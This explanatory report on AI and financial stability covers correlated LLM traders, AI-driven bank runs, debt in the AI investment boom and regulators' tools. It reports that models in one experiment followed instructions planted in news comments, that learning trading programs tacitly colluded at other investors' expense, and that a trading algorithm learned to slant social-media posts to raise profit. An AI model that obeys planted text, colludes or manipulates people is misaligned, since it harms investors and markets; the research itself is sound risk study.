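Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. After removing the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, they found that the remaining parts were correlated, more strongly between more capable models. The correlation was not measurably different when the same company had made both models. The study covered only 21 pairs of models, and the most capable model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it provides little direct evidence about the best models of December 2026.

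If each trader's error has variance σ², and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the average error of N traders has a variance of

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues put the second term at 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Even a large group of these traders therefore has only about as much diversity of opinion as two independent ones. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an even lower figure from a prediction market, where ten language-model forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

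Traders that all act on the same view do no harm when that view is right. In a simulated market for a single asset, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Ross and colleagues then gave every model eight comments per round claiming that the stated fair value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so part of the result came from models following instructions planted in their news. A real news feed could contain such instructions too.

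Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated AI agents that invest many clients' savings in 20 shares, using American share returns from 1990 to 2022. Some agents have a volatility target. If such an agent aims for yearly swings of 12 per cent and measured swings double to 24 per cent, it halves its shareholding. Since the agents all measure the same market, they tend to cut on the same days. These automatic rules caused the market-wide selling in the simulation. Spreading the clients over more AI providers changed the worst losses by only 0.2 per cent. Varying the triggers, spreading sales over several days and limiting the agents' share of trading together cut those losses by 63 per cent.

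This is because an agent with a different opinion about two companies swaps one share for the other, whereas an agent following a risk rule moves money out of shares altogether. The result partly follows from Kohli's design, which only lets agents make small adjustments around a fixed allocation to shares. Agents free to sell all their shares when pessimistic might cause market-wide selling even without a risk rule. But the result fits the ten-fund example, where giving otherwise identical funds different triggers made a large difference.

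If Kohli is right, a non-proliferation regime would do little to prevent simultaneous sales or withdrawals, because the agents' triggers don't depend on who may own a frontier model. The regime could also increase a related risk if it licensed only a few developers, since that would tend to keep AI providers concentrated. At the current concentration, a single compromised provider affects 5.7 times as much of the simulated market as it would if clients were spread evenly across providers.

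Copies of a single model don't always act alike either. *Ex Machina*, a working paper for the ECB by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, describes a test in which AI investors held stakes in a fund with 50 shares. Thirty investors could each withdraw 1 immediately or stay. To pay out each 1, the fund had to sell assets worth 1.25, which reduced what was left for those who stayed. In one version, an investor who stays gets 1.20 if nobody leaves, 1.00 if 20 others leave, and 0.79 if all 29 others leave. So staying is better only for an investor who expects fewer than 20 others to leave.

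Thirty copies of DeepSeek's R1 received the same prompt, with randomness set to zero, and still split between leaving the fund and staying in it. Some wrote in their reasoning that the other copies would probably stay, and some assumed the opposite. When each copy instead received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's health, they all reasoned the same way and left if their estimate was below roughly the cut-off that economic theory predicts.

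Investors using Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error, behaved worse. If the fund had even a small chance of collapse, they withdrew when staying was clearly better on average. Each collapse lowered a program's estimate of the value of staying, and the program then seldom stayed again, so the estimate was rarely corrected. The kind of AI therefore matters as much as how many firms share it, and an authority could not predict a run from knowing only which model each firm used.

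### Whether AI herds less than people

Some researchers expect AI to calm markets because language models don't panic. The main evidence is an experiment by two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2026), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a 2009 study of 32 financial professionals, replacing the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

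The traders buy and sell an asset that turns out to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time and can see what earlier traders did. Herding means ignoring the signal and copying the majority. In a second version, the asset's value usually stays at 50, and traders get a signal only if it has changed.

| | People, version 1 | AI, version 1 | People, version 2 | AI, version 2 |
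|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Herded | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The models avoided herding partly because they mistakenly ignored what other people's trades revealed. In one session, the price had risen to 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 if its signal was good and at 30 if it was bad. Given the earlier trades, the correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought in either case. When Hansen and Lee gave the models guidance on making the most profit, 47 per cent of decisions followed the herd. A trading firm would surely tune its agents for profit, so the results with guidance are a better indication of how agents would behave in real markets. This kind of herding can bring prices closer to the asset's true value, but it still concentrates trades in one direction.

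The models were also less logical than they appear in the table. When red stood for good news and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99 to 51 per cent, and a quarter of decisions were plain errors. All four models are much less capable than the best models of December 2026.

A more basic difficulty is that the experiment gives every trader a separate signal. Suppose an asset is sound, but ten agents will each sell it if they receive a bad signal, and each signal is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If the signals are independent, the chance that all ten agents sell is 0.3 to the power of 10, or about 1 in 170,000. If all ten take their signal from the same news feed, the chance is 3 in 10. The agents do not copy each other in either case. Hansen and Lee say they did not study common behaviour that comes from a shared signal, so their result is compatible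 with the failures that Ross and colleagues found.

Evidence from real markets is missing. Economists can measure herding in trading records, but none of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) did so for AI agents in live trading. Central banks have therefore begun to build their own simulations. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, announced *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project places portfolio managers that run on language models in the same simulated market as others that follow fixed rules, and compares them to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. BIS had published no results by the end of August.

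### Trading algorithms that learn to collude

AI traders could also weaken a market in calm times, which would make a later fire sale worse. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated two traders that are given an asset's true value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. If both trade heavily, the price quickly moves to the true value and neither earns much. They share a larger profit, at other investors' expense, when both hold back.

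The two programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times, and each run continued until neither program had changed its strategy for a million trading periods in a row. They measured profit on a scale from 0, for full competition, to 1, for a perfect cartel. Average profits were well above 0 in every market they tested.

In markets where the price reveals a lot, the programs learned to punish each other for trading too heavily. When an unusual price suggests that one of them has done so, both trade heavily for a while, which costs them both money. In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs held back because heavy trades sometimes lose a great deal through bad luck. After such a loss, a program stops making heavy trades before it can learn that they are profitable on average. The same flaw made the ECB paper's Q-learning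 investors leave a healthy fund.

The columnist Aaron Brown objected to calling this behavior collusion. "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" he asked in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025). The name matters little for financial stability, but the objection points to a legal problem. Competition authorities usually look for an agreement or for messages between firms, and here they would find neither.

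Traders who hold back don't cause a fire sale, but Dou and colleagues found that their markets became less liquid, so a given sale moved the price further. In the ten-fund example, if 100 of sales lowered the price by 1 per cent instead of 0.5, the first fall of 1 per cent would grow to more than 9 per cent, and each fund would lose over 90 per cent of its equity. Doubling the price impact would therefore make the total fall more than two and a half times as large.

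No one knows how much liquidity real markets would lose. The simulated traders used identical algorithms and needed at least 20 million trading periods before their behavior stabilized, in a market whose basic conditions never changed. Collusion also weakened as more traders took part. The study shows that collusion can arise without anyone intending it, but real markets have more traders, who change their methods much more often.

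### How much trading AI agents do now

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She was citing a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, which trading firms run themselves. If the review is right, a fire sale started by AI agents at large trading firms is not an immediate danger. Breeden added that this could change quickly, and that agents responding to the same triggers could amplify price swings during periods of stress.

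AI-written research carries some risk, because traders who read similar analysis may make similar decisions. But people take time to read, argue and decide, which spreads out their sales.

Private investors may be further ahead than the large firms in using AI. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors, in which 62 per cent used AI tools for investment decisions and 22 per cent for help with their portfolios. Volatility targets and similar rules predate AI agents, and funds worth up to $2 trillion use some form of them. The shared triggers that cause most of the damage in Kohli's simulation are therefore already in the market, and AI agents would add to them.

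### Bank runs at machine speed

Like funds, depositors can act alike. If many customers withdraw their money from a bank at once, the bank has to sell assets at a loss, which gives the remaining customers a reason to withdraw too.

On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California asked to withdraw more than $40 billion (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*). That was about a quarter of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank to fail in 2008, had lost $16.7 billion of deposits over ten days. Silicon Valley Bank's customers used telephones, group chats and online banking, without AI agents. The bank expected another $100 billion of withdrawals the next day, a Friday, but regulators closed it that morning. By Sunday the government had guaranteed all its deposits.

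An AI agent that manages savings would remove the remaining delays, because it runs at all hours and needs no time to hear the news and log in. Suppose a bank has deposits of 100 and cash of 15, and agents managing 20 of the deposits withdraw them when the bank's share price drops by a fifth. The bank then has to find 5 more than its cash within minutes, before its managers can arrange a loan from the central bank. If the agents instead move savings to whichever bank pays the most interest, a bank that is slow to raise its rate could lose the same 20 without any sign of trouble.

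Well-designed agents could also prevent runs. In the United States the government insures deposits up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, so an agent that accounts for this rule would not need to move an insured balance. It could also split a large sum among several banks to keep all of it insured. About 94 per cent of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the limit. The greatest danger from automatic withdrawals therefore comes from companies with large cash balances, which also have the most to gain from an agent that manages their cash.

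Fu and colleagues tested seven language models from six families as depositors. In each run, 15 copies of one model held deposits at a bank and decided in each of 12 rounds how likely they were to withdraw. The bank could survive if they left their money in, but it failed in 77 per cent of the 35 runs, including every run with four of the seven models. The failure rate fell to 26 per cent when depositors could form a group whose members promised not to withdraw and the simulation enforced the promise. The promises worked best when many depositors made them early.

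Fu and colleagues deliberately chose a bank close to the point where confidence determines whether it survives, and they had no human depositors for comparison, so the 77 per cent is not a forecast for real banks. The result still weakens the argument that capable models will leave their money in the bank simply because that is best for everyone. It also differs from the split decisions of DeepSeek's R1 in the ECB paper, perhaps because the depositors in Fu and colleagues' experiment could see their bank weaken from one round to the next.

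False rumours could start such a run, and AI makes them easy to produce. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes a trading algorithm that controlled a language model writing social media posts in a simulated market. Without being programmed to mislead, the algorithm learned to slant the posts because this raised its profit, by about 50 per cent according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance*. The study concerned a traded asset, and false stories about those usually lose their effect once people check them. A rumour that a bank is failing is more dangerous because it can prompt enough withdrawals to make the bank fail.

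An agent could check a rumour against the bank's accounts faster than a person. But agents that all read the same false reports might all believe them, as the traders did in the experiment by Ross and colleagues. For now, according to Breeden, consumers mostly let AI agents recommend a purchase or payment but complete it themselves. Technology and payment companies are working to automate that last step. If they extend this automation to savings accounts, the speed of a run will depend mainly on the transfer limits that banks and payment systems set.

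## Debt and share prices in the AI investment boom

AI could also contribute to a financial crisis without an attack or a badly behaved agent. Investors and lenders have paid for chips and data centres because they expect large profits. If those profits are smaller or later than expected, they will lose money even if every model works as intended. Whether such losses become a crisis depends mostly on how much of the money is borrowed, and from whom.

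### Spending, debt and promises to pay

The largest technology companies used to fund most of their investment from income, but they now borrow heavily too. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, as EconoTimes reported in *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That is about five times the total for all of 2023.

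AI-related debt made up about 31 per cent of 2026 borrowing by investment-grade companies outside finance, up from less than 6 per cent in 2023, according to the US Federal Reserve's November stability report, which 樊 (2026) summarised in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值*. These figures don't show how much of the largest companies' investment is funded by debt, because they include other companies' borrowing for AI. The Federal Reserve also found that AI investment might soon outpace the telecoms boom of the 1990s.

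The recorded debt is also much smaller than what the companies have promised to pay. The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of such promises at seven large technology companies, whose recorded debt is a little over $800 billion. The promises include leases that have not started yet, contracts to pay for computing power whether or not the buyer uses it, and guarantees to make up the difference if equipment loses too much value. The ECB used a different method and list of companies and arrived at more than $4 trillion, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

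American accounting rules keep a lease off the tenant's balance sheet until the building or equipment goes into use. Before then, the owner of a planned data centre can borrow against the rent that a technology company has promised. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is financed roughly this way. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80 per cent of the joint venture behind it, which keeps the full debt off Meta's books. The project's bonds had a safe rating of A+ but yielded 6.58 per cent, which is high for that rating.

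Some of these loans may outlast the equipment they paid for. Suppose a company borrows $4 billion to buy chips and repays it in equal parts over eight years, but newer chips make the old ones nearly worthless after five. The company then still owes $1.5 billion, with almost nothing to sell if it can't pay.

### Suppliers that fund their own customers

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer the money to buy its products. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports a profit of $7 billion. If shareholders expect the same profit every year and value the company at 25 times its annual profit, the deal adds $175 billion to its market value before any outside customer has paid for anything.

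It can be sensible for a chipmaker to fund the AI developers that buy its chips. Carmakers have lent money to car buyers for a century, and this works if the buyers earn enough elsewhere to repay the loans. An AI developer likewise needs paying users. Until it has enough of them, investors can't easily tell how much of the demand for chips would exist without the chipmaker's money. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić wrote in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that such circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

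If the customer fails, the supplier also loses both its investment and its future sales to that customer. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and the data-centre company CoreWeave. Alphabet and Amazon have reported income from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, as Lichtenberg noted, so a fall in Anthropic's value would reduce their profits.

### How a fall in AI shares could reach banks

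A fall in share prices would affect household spending first. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, explained that people spend part of their gains when shares rise. They would probably spend less after a fall. If American households lost $10 trillion and cut yearly spending by 3 cents per dollar lost, spending would drop by $300 billion, about 1 per cent of US output. That could cause a recession in a weak year, but it would not by itself stop payments or lending.

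European households would lose money too. *The AI boom*, a post on the ECB's blog by Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026), reports that these households have about €440 billion in American technology shares, mostly through funds, and may not realise how concentrated those funds are. When investors withdraw from a fund, it has to sell shares to pay them, which can set off the kind of fire sale described earlier.

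Losses can reach lenders more directly through loans on data centres. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, using $8 billion of loans and $2 billion from its owners. The technology company that rents it leaves when the lease ends, and the next tenant pays so little that the building is worth only $5 billion. The owners lose their $2 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion. If the technology company had guaranteed a value of $8 billion, it would owe the $3 billion instead, and the lenders would be safe as long as it could pay. But the same few companies have guaranteed many projects, so their financial trouble would affect many lenders at once.

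Some of the lenders are private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies. Banks lend to these funds, and insurers and pension funds invest in them. A fund might have $100 million of loans, half funded by its investors and half by a bank. The investors take the first $50 million of losses, so the bank is fairly safe unless the loans lose more than half their value. But the bank may reduce its lending to the fund as losses rise, leaving the fund with less to lend to other companies.

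Private credit is already under some strain. The Fed found that investors were taking out more money than they were putting into business development companies, which are American funds that lend to smaller firms. These funds were limiting withdrawals. The Fed did not attribute this strain to AI, but it leaves private credit less able to absorb a shock from AI loans.

American banks' exposure to the AI boom extends beyond private credit. The largest banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in financing advanced computing, EconoTimes reported. Much of that is lending to profitable companies. A 5 per cent loss on this exposure would be $50 billion, about what JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, earns in a year. The banks could absorb that loss unless uncertainty about where further losses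 lay made them stop lending to one another. Fed governor Michael Barr warned in November that complex financing could make it harder to tell who bears the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

Euro area banks are less exposed. The ECB expects trouble to reach them mainly through their links with funds and other non-banks. According to Newsquawk's *ECB Financial Stability Review*, the ECB also found that euro area institutions had limited direct exposure to private credit, and judged that private credit alone was unlikely to destabilise the system. Insurers and pension funds could still lose more if shares, risky bonds and loans to heavily indebted companies also fell in price.

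Governments and central banks may have less room to respond than they had after the dot-com bubble. Andersson and colleagues point out that they have less scope to cut interest rates or increase government spending. In a speech on 16 November, Vujčić also warned that AI companies were competing with governments for investors' money (Colliander, *ECB varnar*, 2026). Governments with high debts would find it harder to borrow for a rescue if investors already wanted higher interest rates.

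### Why shares could fall even if AI succeeds

Andersson and colleagues argue that a correction in share prices is likely whether or not AI disappoints. They draw on earlier research about railways, electricity and the internet.

When a new technology is a small part of the economy, investors can spread their money over many other businesses, so its failure would cost them little. They will pay a high price for a small chance of an enormous profit. Once the whole economy uses the technology, its failure would hurt nearly all their investments at once. They then demand a higher expected return for holding shares, so they will pay less for the same future profits.

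Suppose a company will pay its shareholders $5 a year indefinitely. Investors who want a return of 5 per cent will pay $100 for a share. If greater risk leads them to want 7 per cent, they will pay only about $71. To keep the price at $100, the company would have to raise its annual payment to $7. AI may well make that possible, so the price need not fall. The price could also fall without any change in risk, if overconfident investors had paid too much from the start.

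Neither explanation can be used to predict when prices will fall or how high they will be by then. Someone who sold at an early warning might miss years of gains and find that prices after the correction are still above their selling price. The argument is therefore of little use for timing a sale, but it gives banks and supervisors a reason to prepare while prices are high.

Competition could also cause AI shares to fall even if AI succeeds. The ECB warned that cheaper AI models could undermine the profits investors expect, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). Users would gain from lower prices, but a company that had borrowed expecting high prices might not be able to repay its loans.

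### Lagarde's one-in-seven statistic

Lagarde said in Venice that one in seven strong joint rises in share prices and private debt leads to a crisis within two years, so most do not. Il Sole 24 Ore did not name the study behind the figure, so it is hard to know what counted as a strong rise or a crisis, or how often crises occur in ordinary periods.

The estimated chance of a crisis depends heavily on those definitions. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied countries around the world since the Second World War. It found that when lending and asset prices had both grown rapidly over three years, the chance of a crisis within the next three was about 40 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent in normal times. This is much higher than Lagarde's figure, but the paper used demanding cut-offs for rapid growth and allowed an extra year for the crisis to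 arrive. Both figures support the same warning about debt and prices rising together.

Lagarde said in June that the condition did not hold, because private debt was growing only modestly. The Fed's November report mostly supports her. American household debt was low compared with the size of the economy, and company debt was still falling on that measure, although high by historical standards.

Off-balance-sheet promises make this less reassuring. The $3 trillion that the Fed counted is almost a tenth of a year's US output, and statistics on company debt leave most of it out. Adding the whole amount to those statistics would exaggerate the problem, because many payments fall due over decades and some data-centre owners have already recorded loans against the same promised rent. But a boom financed this way could create dangerous obligations while the usual measure of private debt barely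 rose. By late September, Lagarde herself was warning the European Parliament about corporate debt and an AI bubble (Torbidoni, 2026, *Lagarde mette in guardia dalla 'bolla' dell'IA*).

### Loans to companies that AI replaces

Lenders could also lose money if AI works very well. A software company might have sales of $100 million, costs of $70 million and debts of $200 million at 10 per cent interest. After costs, it has $30 million left, which covers its $20 million of interest. If it loses 12 per cent of its sales because customers can get an AI model to write their software instead, and its costs stay the same, it has only $18 million left and can't pay the interest in full. The lender can't recover much by selling the company, because its code and customer contracts have lost value for the same reason.

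Lenders routinely deal with single defaults, but many businesses could default at once if AI can do their work. Lenders might not have noticed this common exposure, since loans to an accounting firm and a translation agency look like separate risks until the same model can do both jobs. Workers who lost their jobs might also fall behind on their mortgages. At the ECB's annual conference in Portugal, central bankers discussed AI's possible effects on bank lending and labour markets, according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

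There is little evidence so far of actual loan losses from this scenario. Losses would also be limited because other companies and workers would become more productive and could repay their loans more easily. Lagarde told the European Parliament that AI could add 0.3 to 0.4 per cent a year to productivity over a decade. However, the gains may go to shareholders and users while lenders bear the losses.

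Lenders would do worst if AI replaced many of their borrowers and competition kept AI companies from earning much. Loans to software companies and loans on data centres could then fail together, even if a bank had made one to hedge against losses on the other.

### Evidence that the damage would be limited

Falls in share prices have usually done much less harm when little debt was involved. American shares lost about half their value between 2000 and 2002, yet the recession was mild and the banks stayed open. The fall in house prices before 2008 was far more damaging, because households and banks had both borrowed heavily against houses. *Leveraged Bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015), a study of 17 countries over 140 years, found that bubbles financed by credit led to deeper recessions and slower recoveries than other bubbles.

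The AI boom still looks more like the first case than the second, although borrowing is moving it towards the second. The largest companies have strong income from advertising, cloud computing and software, which limited their need to borrow until this year. The Fed also found that American banks' capital was close to its highest level on record. Hedge funds, however, had more leverage than at any time since the data began in 2013.

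The direct loss to American output from an end to the boom might also be modest. The United States imports much of the equipment, so part of any cut in spending would fall on foreign suppliers. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that without investment in data centres and information technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). A calculation that removes the investment but not the imports overstates the boom's contribution to American output. A banking crisis would cause further losses, which could be much larger.

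People who work in finance have become more worried about AI. In the Fed's autumn survey of risks to the American financial system over the next 12 to 18 months, 87 per cent of respondents named AI, up from 50 per cent in May, as 赵 (2026) reported in *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险*. Their concerns about AI included high share prices, complicated financing and cyberattacks. They expected the most severe consequences from cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt. The number of people who are concerned is only weak evidence of how likely a crisis is.

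### How restrictions on AI would affect the boom

Limiting the spread of AI models would not remove this risk. Data centre owners have to repay their loans however widely a model spreads, and the users who are allowed to buy AI may still not spend enough to cover the repayments.

A non-proliferation regime might support AI share prices for a while. If it restricted cheap open-weight models, the leading developers would face less competition and could charge more. Investors might then lend them more, which would increase the losses if the developers later fell short of expectations. A regime that closed off foreign markets would instead hurt share prices, because developers would have to recover the same costs from fewer customers.

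A sudden ban on training larger models, which some proposed treaties might require, could itself set off the fall. Demand for new chips would drop while the leases, loans and guarantees remained in force. Share prices would probably fall the same day, and lenders would have to work out which half-built data centres still had a use. Governments might decide that the danger from AI justified these losses. They could reduce the losses by announcing limits well in advance and letting companies finish or renegotiate existing projects, but a long notice period would also give developers time to train the models the ban was meant to prevent.

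## What financial regulators can require and test

Financial regulators can tell a bank how much capital to hold, which backups to test and which suppliers to drop, but they have no authority over what an AI company builds. Most of these powers are older than AI, and each works against only some of the dangers described so far.

### Capital and liquidity rules

A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. With assets of 100 and capital of 8, a bank can lose 8 and still repay everyone. Capital rules therefore protect banks well against bad loans to data-centre owners, or to companies that AI replaces. They help much less in a cyberattack, because a bank that can't read its own records can't make payments, however much capital it has.

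Bank capital rules don't apply to hedge funds, but regulators can limit these funds' borrowing by setting how much of its own money a fund must put in when it borrows from a bank. In the fire-sale example, ten funds each held bonds worth 100 with only 5 of their own money, and a 1 per cent fall in price grew to 3.5 per cent. If each fund had to put in 10, the same shock would grow to about 1.7 per cent. The funds would earn less in good years, and some would look for less demanding lenders abroad.

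International liquidity standards require large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The standards assume, for example, that 5 per cent of stable, insured household deposits and 40 per cent of companies' uninsured deposits will leave in that time. A bank with 60 per cent of its deposits in the household category and 40 per cent in the company category therefore needs liquid assets equal to 19 per cent of its total deposits. Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked for about 25 per cent of its deposits in a single day. If regulators assumed that 60 per cent of the company deposits would leave, the bank in the example would need liquid assets equal to 27 per cent of its deposits. It could then cover withdrawals on that scale, but it would have less to lend, by an amount equal to 8 per cent of its deposits.

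Even 27 might not be enough if AI agents withdrew the money within an hour, because the bank would need time to sell its bonds. Cecchetti and colleagues propose recalibrating capital and liquidity rules for AI, but say all their proposals need further analysis. Regulators have little evidence on how fast agents would move deposits, so any new percentage would be partly a guess.

### Emergency loans from central banks

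A central bank loan can save a sound bank from selling assets at a loss, but the central bank needs time to check the loans or securities that the bank offers as collateral. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged too little collateral to the Federal Reserve before its run and couldn't move more there in time.

Banks can solve much of this problem by pledging collateral in advance. In the earlier example, a bank with 15 in cash had to pay out 20 within minutes. If it had already pledged loans worth 10 to a central bank that lent 70 per cent of their value, it could borrow 7 immediately and cover the missing 5.

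Emergency loans are less useful after a cyberattack that has altered a bank's records, because the central bank may be unable to tell whether the bank is sound. They also don't reach most investment funds. Cecchetti and colleagues want central banks to adjust their lending facilities for AI. Wider access to loans would make fire sales less likely, but funds that expected a rescue might borrow more before a crisis.

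### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker pauses trading when prices move too far. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent they close until the next day. A pause gives people time to check rumours and buyers time to return, as they did after the five-second pause in the flash crash of 2010.

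Pauses can also make people sell sooner. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause when shares fell by 5 per cent and a full closure at 7 per cent. Investors who feared being locked in rushed to sell before the limit. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. AI agents could continuously track how close prices are to such a limit, so they might make such a rush worse.

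A circuit breaker doesn't reduce what a leveraged fund owes. If the fund's lenders still want their money, it will sell when trading resumes, or sell something else in a market that is still open. Most government bonds trade directly between dealers and investors, so no single exchange can halt trading in them.

EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can cancel all their orders at once. Breeden has raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Stopping only the AI agents would be risky, because some of them may be buying. Suppose investors want to sell 100 shares and buy 80, and agents account for 60 of the sales and 56 of the purchases. Without the agents, people want to sell 40 shares and buy 24, so buyers would take 60% of the shares for sale instead of 80%.

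### Rules for banks' technology and suppliers

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's main financial law against cyberattacks and outages, has applied to most financial firms since January 2025. Each firm's board must approve a system for managing technology risk, and contracts with technology suppliers must include certain terms (Linklaters, *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*, 2026). Firms must also report major incidents, and the most important firms must let professional testers attack their live systems at least every three years.

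These duties apply to each firm separately, so they do little about software that many firms share. DORA also gives the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate national supervisors of banks, insurers and markets, direct oversight of critical third-party suppliers. The ESAs can inspect these suppliers, make recommendations and fine those that refuse to cooperate. Their first list of critical suppliers, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

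A supplier can decline to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can then order financial firms to stop using that supplier. But if a hundred banks had to leave the same cloud provider at once, the order could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent. The threat is more credible against suppliers that banks can easily replace, but those suppliers also pose less risk.

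Britain's regime for critical third parties also began in January 2025. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct, can make rules directly for a supplier, but only once the Treasury designates it as critical. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any.

### The ECB's test of 109 banks

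The ECB tested 109 banks against a general cyberattack from January to July 2024, almost two years before Anthropic announced Mythos. The ECB's description of the test (ECB, 2024) did not mention AI, but some reports of Lagarde's speech in Venice, including The Next Web's, said the cyberattack was AI-powered.

In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attacker had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The banks had to show how they would respond and recover. All 109 answered a questionnaire and sent documents. Supervisors chose 28 for closer testing. Those banks also had to carry out a real recovery of their systems, prove that it had worked and host a visit from supervisors.

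The ECB found that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It told them to work on keeping services going after an attack, on their backups and on their outside suppliers, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB’s Cyber Security Test Shows ‘Room for Improvement’ for Banks* (2024). The ECB published few details to avoid helping attackers, which was sensible but leaves outsiders unable to judge how many banks would have recovered in time. The results fed into the ECB's yearly assessment of each bank but did not change the capital it expected banks to hold.

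The test is still relevant to AI because it assumed the attacker was already inside. A bank with damaged records has to restore them whether a person or a model did the damage. AI makes it more likely that many banks will have to do so at once, while relying on the same suppliers and specialists. Showing that 28 banks can each recover alone is weak evidence that they could all recover in the same week. Breeden argues that authorities should now treat simultaneous disruption as more likely and build stress tests around it.

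The test may have persuaded banks to spend more on security. Cyprus Mail's *ECB cyber test sparks major shift in bank defences* (2026) reports an average rise of 45 per cent, with the largest increases at banks that had previously spent too little. The article dates the test to April 2026, so its figures may be unreliable. Banks also had other reasons to spend more in those years, and higher spending doesn't always make a bank safer.

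### Backup systems and help from other banks

Breeden has suggested going further than current rules. She asks whether important firms should have to keep a completely separate system that can take over if the main one fails, and whether they should be able to rebuild their core systems quickly on empty machines.

A separate backup could greatly reduce the danger from shared software. In the example of 20 banks with one shared component, an attacker breaks the component about once a century and cripples every bank. If each bank has a backup that doesn't use the component and works 90 per cent of the time, the chance of losing five or more banks in the same year falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,300. Backups that run the same component would leave the risk at 1 in 100, so the separation is worth paying for, even though banks would have to maintain two sets of software and train staff on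 both.

Breeden also suggests that one bank could take over another's basic functions during a disruption. Her model is Power Banking, which Ukraine's central bank launched in 2022. Under it, selected bank branches have generators and backup connections so they can stay open when Russian attacks cut the electricity.

To do something similar after a cyberattack, a bank would need to keep a recent copy of its customers' balances somewhere the attacker couldn't reach, in a format other banks could read. If a bank with a million customers went offline and another bank paid each of them up to £200 a week, the second bank could pay out £200 million in the first week. It would want a guarantee that someone would repay it, and a way to stop fraudsters from claiming the money. The arrangement would work well if one bank was down, but not if the same attack had hit most of the others.

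### When safety rules delay patches

Rules meant to keep banks' systems stable require banks to assess, test and document changes to them. The ESRB warns that these procedures may slow down defensive measures. Such delays can leave the systems open to attack, which is a serious concern now that attackers can turn a patch into a working exploit within hours.

In the earlier example, a bank that took five days to install each patch was open to attack for 140 days a year. Attackers needed eight hours to write an exploit, so installing each patch in 12 hours would reduce the bank's exposure to 5 days a year. But the bank would also have less time to check whether a patch breaks its own systems.

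Abolishing the tests would therefore be a mistake, but a bank could run some of them after installing an urgent patch. It could install the patch on 5% of its computers, wait an hour for problems and then install it on the rest. DORA's detailed rules already allow emergency changes that a bank documents and approves afterwards. Banks may be reluctant to make such changes, because supervisors and customers notice an outage but rarely notice when a flaw stays open for a week and no attacker exploits it. Supervisors could reduce this bias by measuring how long banks leave serious flaws open.

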